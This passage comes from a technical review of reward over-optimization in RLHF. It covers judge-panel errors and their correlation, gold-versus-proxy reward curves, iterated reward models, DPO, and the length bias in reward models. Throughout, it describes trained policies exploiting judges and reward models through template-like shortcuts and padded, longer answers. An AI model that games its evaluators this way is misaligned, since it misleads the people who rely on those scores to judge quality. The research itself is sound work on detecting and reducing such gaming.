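Any of these judges would have produced a rising gold curve without any gain in accuracy. Measuring their error rates before training would not have solved the problem, because someone who applied the unanimous panel's error rates from before training to its later pass rate would have concluded that accuracy had doubled, to about 42%.

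Judge errors can also lower the curve. The Llama judge accepted fewer correct answers after training. If its acceptance of wrong answers had stayed at 48%, its pass rate would have fallen from 54% to 51% with almost no change in accuracy.

Zhou's setting was extreme because the policy had to answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. When the models could reason in writing, accuracy was much higher and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was far smaller. The wrong answers that the judge passed after training were also shorter on average than those it had passed before, so longer answers do not explain the effect. Neither experiment measures how a held-out judge's error rates change as medical answers grow longer.

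Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument cannot rule out that the gold judge's errors change with the policy. So they also examined which criteria the training judge overclaimed and how the policy's writing had changed, and found signs of template-like shortcuts, which make a real loss of quality more likely. A more direct check would be to have experts grade answers from an early and a late checkpoint, and then compare the gold judge's error rates on the two sets.

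### How well the panel matches experts

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with experts, but not on answers from the policies they trained. Medical and science experts marked criteria as met or not met for 100 prompts in each field, about 3,200 labels per field. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for each verdict combines how often the experts agree when the judge gives that verdict with how often the judge gives it when the experts do. Averaging the two scores means a judge can't do well just by favoring the more common verdict.

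| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel clearly beats the weak training judge, by 4.2 points in medicine and 5.8 in science. It beats the strong training judge by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, and one panel member, GPT-5.4, does slightly worse than that judge in both fields. With about 3,200 labels, sampling error alone could produce differences this small.

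When two judges disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, exactly one of them matches the expert, so their disagreement rate and their rates of agreement with experts give a rough estimate of how often experts would side with each. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria. If macro-F1 is treated as a plain rate of agreement, the panel's lead implies that experts would side with it in about 62% of those disputes. The strong judge disagreed with the panel on about 8% of criteria, and experts would side with the panel in only about 52% of those. The disagreement rates come from a different set of answers, so both estimates are approximate. The panel may be more reliable than average in disputes where all three members reject a credit, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

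The panel can still help check the strong judge. In Bai and colleagues' split test, the two reward models were designed to be equally good, yet comparing them revealed exploitation because the policy had trained against only one. A growing number of disputed credits would therefore be informative even if the panel were no more accurate than the training judge. But an individual disputed credit doesn't prove that the strong judge made an error.

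The validation may also understate the panel's advantage. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the panel's scores are within the range of agreement among human experts. If experts disagree this often, even a perfect judge might score little above 80, and better judges would be hard to tell apart.

The result is also hard to apply to trained policies, because the experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the test as evidence of the panel's general competence at applying rubrics. It didn't measure the panel's accuracy on much longer answers written by a small model that has spent hundreds of steps learning to satisfy a judge. A judge's agreement with humans can fall sharply even when no model has been trained to satisfy it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that reached 80% agreement with human labels on the small subset used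 to tune it, but 51.9% on the full set. Part of that drop comes from the tuning itself, which Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did not undergo.

### Shared errors

Adding judges to a panel helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose $N$ judges are equally noisy, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\gamma$. Averaging their scores then reduces the noise as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

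$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\gamma}$$

As $N$ grows, this number approaches but never exceeds $1/\gamma$. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) compared the scores of 13 open-weight judges on three datasets. The average correlation between two judges was 0.49 on HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback.

| Correlation $\gamma$ | 3 judges | 10 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
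| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.49 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

By this measure, a panel of three is worth at most about one and a half judges, and a panel of similar judges of any size would not be worth much more than two.

These correlations are between scores, however, and the formula uses correlations between errors. Good judges give similar scores partly because they recognize the same good answers. If quality varies as much as each judge's error does, the scores of two judges with independent errors will still correlate at 0.5. Acharya and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between judges in whether they came close to the reference score on the same answers. It was between 0.45 and 0.53 on both HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback, which again makes three judges equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. So the figure of 0.71 probably exaggerates the problem on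 UltraFeedback, but the conclusion about small panels hardly changes. Zhou found correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between judges' acceptances of wrong answers, where recognizing quality cannot explain agreement. At those values, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 to 1.9 independent ones.

The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study appear to overlap even more. The strong training judge and the panel each disagree with the medical experts on about 20% of criteria, but with each other on only 8%. They must therefore both disagree with the experts on about 16% of criteria, which is four-fifths of the strong judge's disagreements with the experts. For the weak judge, the share is a little over half. The experts will be wrong in some of these cases. The rest are errors that a policy could exploit without producing any overclaims, because the panel would also give the credit.

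Effective panel size also describes only random error, not a bias the judges share. If every judge adds two points per hundred words, so does their average, whether the panel has three judges or a hundred. Changing the voting rule doesn't solve this either. Zhou proves that if every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, then making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the rate at which the panel accepts them under majority voting, unanimity or any similar rule.

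Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, describe a shared bias that overall figures conceal. They trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using judges with strict thresholds. When a judge from one of four labs rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The judges were particularly weak on capitals of former states. The starting model correctly answered twelve such questions in the training set, but a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those answers. Two models trained on the panel's verdicts then refused to name 85% and 95% of such capitals that they had previously named correctly. Overall accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" did not reveal this. A macro-F1 of 80 could similarly conceal poor judgment of one kind of answer, such as very long ones.

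Changing how a judge reaches its verdict can help more than adding another judge. Zhou's Qwen judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. This works for math problems because the judge can check whether the two final answers match. A judge of medical advice could also write its own answer first, but it would still have to decide whether a longer answer was better.

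## Gold-score curves under learned reward models

The earliest evidence that quality peaks and then falls came from human raters, who compared answers from policies optimized progressively further against a reward model.

### Human ratings

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, with a reward model fitted to labelers' choices between summaries. To find out how long the reward model stayed useful, they trained a range of policies against one early version of it, varying the KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.10 gave a KL divergence of 3.8, a coefficient of 0.05 gave 19, and the most heavily optimized policy reached about 250. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the ones the original posters had written.

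Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preferences and the predictions moved in opposite directions. Each point on this curve is a separate policy with a different penalty, so the curve shows the effect of stronger optimization, not the course of a single run.

The reward models were biased toward longer summaries. In one test, labelers edited summaries to improve them, then other labelers and the reward models chose between the original and edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the humans and the larger reward model both preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the humans preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the larger reward model only 66% (the paper's main text gives 63%).

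Stiennon and colleagues describe the summaries from the most heavily optimized policy as "clearly long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies". For one post, a person's summary was 17 words long and the policy's was 34, starting with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Odd phrases such as "negatively effecting" recur across samples. Length was not the only problem, since cutting this summary to 17 words would not have made it good.

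Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, repeated the experiment with general instructions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on example answers, had crowdworkers compare pairs of its answers to 10,000 instructions, and trained a reward model on the crowdworkers' preferences. Crowdworkers then compared each policy's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 other instructions. The starting model won 44% of these comparisons and the best PPO policy won 55%. The win rate peaked after 40 to 80 of a planned 390 steps, then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

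They also published the average length of answers at several checkpoints, in characters, both for this run and for one trained on preferences from simulated annotators (prompted language models):

| Source of preferences | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 278 | – | 683 | 624 | 496 |
| Simulated annotators | 278 | 638 | – | 863 | – |

In the crowdworker run, answers more than doubled in length by step 40, then shrank by 27% by step 200, so further growth in length cannot explain the falling win rate. Crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time, so the shortening may even have lowered the win rate. In the simulated run, answers were still growing at step 80. But that run used a KL penalty one-tenth as strong, so the difference between the runs may not be due to the source of the preferences.

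### The synthetic gold experiments

Evaluating one policy with crowdworkers cost Dubois and colleagues $242, which makes it expensive to learn what moves the peak in quality. Gao and colleagues had avoided this expense by using a gold reward model instead of crowdworkers. When the gold model labeled pairs of answers to train the proxies, it always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels had no random errors. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

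They optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the starting policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-$n$ changes no parameters, but the answers it keeps have a different distribution from the starting policy's, with a KL divergence of

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

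This is about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fit the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ drives the early gain and $\beta$ causes the eventual decline. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty's coefficient.

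The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is its position.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the gold score there is $\beta d$. Suppose a reinforcement learning run has $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.15$. These values are invented, but they make the shape easy to see:

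| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.11 (peak) |
| 144 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak. The gold score is within 4% of its maximum at any KL divergence between 30 and 90, so noise in the gold score could cause a large error in the estimated position of the peak but only a small one in its estimated height.

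Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to steps. Under the formula, quality falls back to its starting level at $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance at which it peaks. A run that peaked at step 200 would therefore return to its starting quality at around step 540.

Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-$n$ formula more strictly than their reinforcement learning formula. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several alternatives, and checked that a fit to the early part of a run extrapolated to the later part. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it is probably wrong near the start of training. They found no satisfactory formula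 for the proxy scores.

### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, the gold score peaked later and higher. Across reward models of different sizes, all trained on 90,000 comparisons, $\alpha$ hardly changed in the reinforcement learning runs, while $\beta$ fell steadily as size increased. The position of the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a small change in $\beta$ can move it a lot. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 245 and raises its height from 1.11 to 1.88.

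More preference data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped little. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons lowered the error on held-out pairs only from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Guessing gives an error of 0.693.

Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison involved only two sizes.

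A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, but not the gold score. Because this widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs. They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, yet the two methods looked similar when gold score was plotted against proxy score, with PPO reaching a somewhat higher peak.

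Errors in the preference labels may matter too. Dubois and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ lowered quality when they flipped 25% of their simulated annotators' labels at random, but not when they flipped 17.5% or none. Over-optimization doesn't require noisy labels, though, since the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell without any such noise. The difference may be due to model size, because Dubois and colleagues built their reward model from a 7-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size of Gao and colleagues' largest proxy. With clean labels, quality under the larger model may have peaked beyond the 1,024 samples they usually drew.

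### Retraining and combining reward models

New comparisons of the current policy's answers should correct a reward model that extrapolates badly, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this would help. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

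$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

In the invented example, splitting the run up to the peak into four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.11 to about 2.65. Each additional round adds less than the one before, because the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of rounds, $k$.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a policy with 410 million parameters against proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores and the preference labels. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They scored the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

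In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence. Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some over-optimization remained in the fourth.

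The results were worst when each round continued from the previous round's policy, even though the formula assumes this procedure. In that setup, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is not a fair test of the formula, because the predicted gain comes from keeping each round short, and these rounds were long enough to over-optimize. The next reward model therefore started with a policy that was already damaged.

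Combining several reward models is another option. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested it in a setup like Gao and colleagues', where averaging the models' scores brought limited improvement, according to Wolf and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues also found limited benefit across rounds with their smaller proxies, where averaging the scores of all the proxies so far did not clearly beat using the newest one alone. By the fourth round with the larger proxies, both averaging and a more cautious rule that uses the lowest score any proxy gives came close to the results of training on all the data.

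### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its quality curves have a similar shape. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarization task. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven strengths of KL constraint, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

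Win rates rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. Under loose constraints, the largest models peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly over-optimized at all. The reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fit about as well, so these results are not evidence for the logarithm over that quadratic.

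Rafailov and colleagues cite *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) for the finding that responses also lengthen throughout DPO training, while the win rate stops improving after a certain point. To measure the role of length, they calculated how much of the variation in DPO's implicit reward could be explained by answer length at each model size and checkpoint. This reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability at the start of training.

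Length explained more in the smallest model, which over-optimized most, but also under tight KL constraints, where over-optimization was milder. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with little capacity or a tight KL constraint rely more on simple features such as length. If so, something other than length must cause at least part of the damage under loose constraints. A run with a length penalty supports this. Its win rates were higher after correction for length, but its quality still peaked and fell, perhaps even more sharply than without the penalty.

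### When the feature is unknown

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a divergence that is hard to attribute to length bias in the preference data. Its developers trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with another of their language models choosing the better answer in each pair. They kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers comparable across the dataset. When they trained a policy with this reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. The final recipe used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second reinforcement learning stage.

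Matching the average lengths removes one reason for a reward model to favor long answers, but the model may still have a length bias. A fall in programming performance also doesn't prove that the policy's everyday answers got worse. The reward model scored answers to general questions, and training on those questions could have weakened only the policy's programming.

Even a proper gold score does not identify the feature responsible for a decline. Gao and colleagues printed the answers that best-of-$n$ selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a small proxy with 12 million parameters:

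| $n$ | Selected answer | Words | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 2 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | A sentence about a tornado | 22 | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A sentence about a pothole | 25 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between $n = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the answer became longer, wrong and oddly worded, and its gold score fell. At $n = 30{,}000$ it was longer still and just as wrong, yet the gold model scored it above the correct answer. Averaging over many questions smooths out such reversals, but it also combines the effects of length, accuracy and style. Gao and colleagues mention that policies in their other experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better, but their gold curves do not include length and so cannot show how much length contributed to the decline.

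## How much of the measured gain from RLHF is length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes from writing more. They used PPO, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, and three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to open-ended questions, and human raters chose the better answer in each pair. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies and no human choices. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them under a prompt that asked for an unhelpful reply, and the other reply counts as preferred.

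### Comparing answers of similar length

On all three datasets, PPO raised the reward model's score and made answers longer. To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide. Answers in the same bucket have nearly the same length, so if the average reward in a bucket rises, something other than length must account for the rise. They averaged these rises over the buckets, giving more weight to fuller ones, and called the result the non-length reward gain:

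$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar{r}_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{r}_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$, counting both models, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Dividing the result of the formula by the overall rise in average reward gives the share of the gain that is not due to length.

Suppose each model writes 100 answers, and they all fall into two buckets:

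| Bucket | Answers before | Average reward before | Answers after | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 80 | 0.0 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 200–219 tokens | 20 | 1.0 | 80 | 1.1 |

Average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Within each length bucket it rises by 0.1, so about 14% of the gain (0.1/0.7) is not due to length. The other 0.6 arises because 60 of every 100 answers moved to a bucket where rewards are one point higher. The two parts add up exactly to the total gain if both models supply the same number of answers and every bucket has some from each.

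The real results were:

| Dataset | Average tokens | Total reward gain | Non-length share | Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

By these figures, the shift to longer answers accounts for about 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. (The paper's text puts the figure for WebGPT and RLCD at 70–90%, which is too low for the standard WebGPT run.)

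The Stack result is partly due to the limit of about 256 tokens on answer length. The starting model's answers already averaged 203 tokens, so the policy could not gain much by writing more. Singhal and colleagues add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

The WebGPT figure has a different weakness. Answers averaged 100 tokens before PPO and 230 after, so few from the two models fall into the same length bucket, and a bucket with answers from only one model can't be used for comparison. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, which holds the policy closer to its starting point. On WebGPT, the answers then averaged only 120 tokens, which gives much more overlap, and the non-length share rose to 15.1%. But the non-length gain hardly changed, from 0.02 to 0.03. The share rose mainly because the gain from length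 shrank, which cut the total gain from 0.82 to 0.20.

Other attempts to restrain length during PPO had similar results. Penalizing length in the reward or leaving long answers out of the updates often kept the reward from rising. When training did work, answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was lower than under standard PPO.

The buckets also pool answers to different questions, which could distort the shares in either direction. Suppose the starting model writes 200 tokens only when a question is easy for it and it can answer in detail, while the trained policy writes 200 tokens on every question. The long bucket then compares the starting model's answers to its easiest questions with the trained policy's answers to all questions, which makes the non-length gain look smaller than it is. Comparing long and short answers to the same question would avoid this.

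Some of the growth in length on WebGPT may also come from different token limits in training and evaluation. Training cut answers off at 156 tokens, while evaluation allowed 256, and the trained policy's answers averaged 230. The reward model therefore never scored roughly the last third of a typical answer during training.

### A reward that only counts tokens

The non-length share describes only the proxy score. For a second measure, Singhal and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators to compare each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. They also trained policies with a reward that depends only on length:

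$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is 1 when an answer $y$ has the target length $L$, and falls equally for shorter and longer answers. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, answers of 78 and 234 tokens both score 0.5. The targets for RLCD and Stack were 120 and 250 tokens. As a simpler baseline, the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate over the starting model, with average length in tokens in parentheses.

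| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the results for the reward model, which was trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, are indistinguishable from those for the length-only reward on all three datasets.

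Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favor longer answers. That preference could inflate both policies' win rates over the starting model, but it doesn't explain why the policies tied. On Stack and RLCD, the two policies wrote answers of almost equal length. On WebGPT, the policy with the learned reward wrote nearly twice as much, which should have helped it if the annotators favor length, but it led by only two points.

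Length alone does not explain the gain in win rate. On RLCD, the longest of eight samples averaged 117 tokens and won 52% of comparisons. The policy trained on the length-only reward averaged only 98 tokens but won 64%. WebGPT shows the same pattern, so training must have changed something besides length.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repeating a sentence would raise the length-only reward as much as adding a useful one, but repetition is improbable under the starting model and so incurs a larger penalty. Writing a more descriptive answer may be the way to reach the target length with the smallest penalty. The runs without a KL penalty fit this explanation, since their win rates on WebGPT and RLCD were close to 50%. The RLCD run is a poor test, though, because its answers averaged 163 tokens against a target of 120. The researchers also chose the targets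 by hand, to lengthen answers without making them too long, so the formula contains some human judgment about answer length.

If a length-only reward can improve answers in this way, a learned reward that favors length can too. Some of the 98% on WebGPT may therefore reflect useful content in the added text.

An increase in reward that doesn't come from length need not make answers better. On Stack, more than half of the reward gain had nothing to do with length, yet PPO with the learned reward won 58% of comparisons, only one percentage point more than choosing the longest of eight samples.

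### Where the preference for length comes from

PPO does not lengthen answers under every reward. To check this, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences for harmless answers, where a brief refusal is often the safest reply. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. Similarly, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a reward for factual consistency quickly made summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers.

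The reward models for helpfulness behaved very differently. The correlations below are averages over sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot have produced them.

| Dataset | Pairs with the longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of length and reward | Correlation after balancing the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
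| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length even when the data favors longer answers only slightly, because the correlation measures how closely the scores follow length, not how well length predicts the labels. A model that scored answers only by token count would have a correlation of 1 on any dataset, including WebGPT, where choosing the longer answer is right only 55.7% of the time. The actual WebGPT reward model was right about 6 percentage points more often than that rule, so it had learned little besides length.

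To see how the reward models came to rely on length, Singhal and colleagues trained each one for five passes over its data and tracked its margin on every pair, meaning the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Most margins stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. When pairs were grouped by their margin averaged over training, raters had usually preferred the longer answer in the groups with large positive margins and the shorter answer in those with large negative margins, where the model had scored the longer answer higher. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which also had the lowest non-length share. A small number of easy pairs in which the longer answer was preferred may therefore have had an outsized influence on what the models learned.

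The last column of the table shows the results after the researchers tried to remove the imbalance by discarding pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation but also lowered the model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so the imbalance in the labels cannot be the only source of the correlation.

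Stack was the exception. The balanced reward model kept an accuracy of 61.9%, and the policy trained against it wrote 148 tokens on average, down from the starting model's 203. The simulated annotators preferred its answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. PPO can therefore produce a gain without longer answers if the preference data contain something besides length to learn.

DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets. On WebGPT, for example, they grew from 100 to 164 tokens. DPO has no separate reward model, so this too suggests that the preference data are an important source of the effect.

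### Length in preference data

Other preference data show imbalances of similar size, including the 62% preference for longer answers among Dubois and colleagues' crowdworkers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and 57.7% in the PRISM dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were slightly longer on average than rejected ones, and that length only modestly influenced which answer people chose.

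We cannot tell from these figures whether people like length itself or something that comes with it. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shows that training a reward model sometimes cannot separate the two either. Suppose the labels depend on a weighted sum of quality and length, which rise in exact proportion in the training data. If the two are scaled so that they rise by equal amounts, a model that gives quality a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0 makes the same predictions as one that gives each a weight of 1. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, but they would score a padded answer differently.

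In real data, the shorter answer is better in some pairs, so length and quality are not perfectly proportional. These pairs make it possible to separate quality from length, but they are a minority, and in Singhal and colleagues' analysis the reward models tended to get them confidently wrong.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, treat length as a confounder, a feature that influences the labels without being what people want. They scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data and found a strong correlation between length and reward, which they say contradicts human intent. The correlation alone does not show this, because some questions need longer answers, and a longer answer to the same question may contain more of what the reader needs. Lamparth and colleagues cite work that attributes part of the correlation to real information.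 They also cite a finding that reward rises little with length beyond about 100 tokens, which is consistent with diminishing returns.

Training can nonetheless push length far beyond anything in the preference data. In *Helping or Herding?*, the preferred summaries of Reddit posts were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but RLHF doubled the length of the policy's summaries. Averaging five reward models that differed from the start of pretraining was meant to limit such effects, but length still grew because all five models gave longer summaries higher scores.

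### Newer reward models

Singhal and colleagues' reward models were small and not very accurate. A 13-billion-parameter version was only slightly more accurate, which suggests that size was not the main limitation. Developers have since trained reward models on data selected to remove the preference for length, and *One Bias After Another* tested four of these alongside an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model. The researchers measured correlations using 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions. They also ran the math test described earlier, in which a reward model must score a correct solution above an incorrect one. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words and the verbose ones 477.

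| Reward model | Correlation of length and reward, same prompt | Accuracy, concise solution | Accuracy, verbose solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | 79.3% | 67.5% |

The older model did no better than chance on concise solutions but usually chose the correct solution when that solution was verbose, which suggests that it was mostly rewarding length. The newer models' accuracy instead fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution was verbose, so they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one.

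All five correlations are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. Better reward models cannot explain the whole difference, because even the DeBERTa model, which clearly favors verbose solutions, had a correlation of only 0.168. Part of the difference is probably due to the two studies using different prompts and different models to write the answers.

The results also show that pooling prompts can inflate a correlation. For the same set of answers, the average size of the correlation was 0.32 across all prompts pooled together and 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. The smaller figure is more relevant, at least under GRPO, because the policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Shen and colleagues' plot of 4,000 answers may therefore overstate the pressure toward length.

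*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, also found a milder preference for length. For each of 5,000 prompts, a reward model chose among five candidate answers. The chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the model picked the longest candidate 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The answers were already around 5,000 characters long, so extra length may have added little.

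Lamparth and colleagues ran the closest recent counterpart to Singhal and colleagues' PPO experiments, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against the Skywork Llama reward model. After 600 steps with no length penalty, average response length had risen about 6%, from 192 to 204 tokens, compared with 130% for PPO on WebGPT. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions barely changed.

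This supports the view that a reward model with a weak preference for length produces little growth, but the two runs also differed in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which left limited room above 192. They also started from a model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, while the WebGPT policy started from a model that had only imitated example answers. Some of the lengthening that Singhal and colleagues observed may already have happened before Lamparth and colleagues began their run.

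## Are longer, more detailed answers better or only judged better

Raters choose the longer of two answers more often than not, and reward models learn from those choices. A policy that learns to write more is improving if the longer answers are better, but otherwise it is exploiting the raters' mistake.

### The two views

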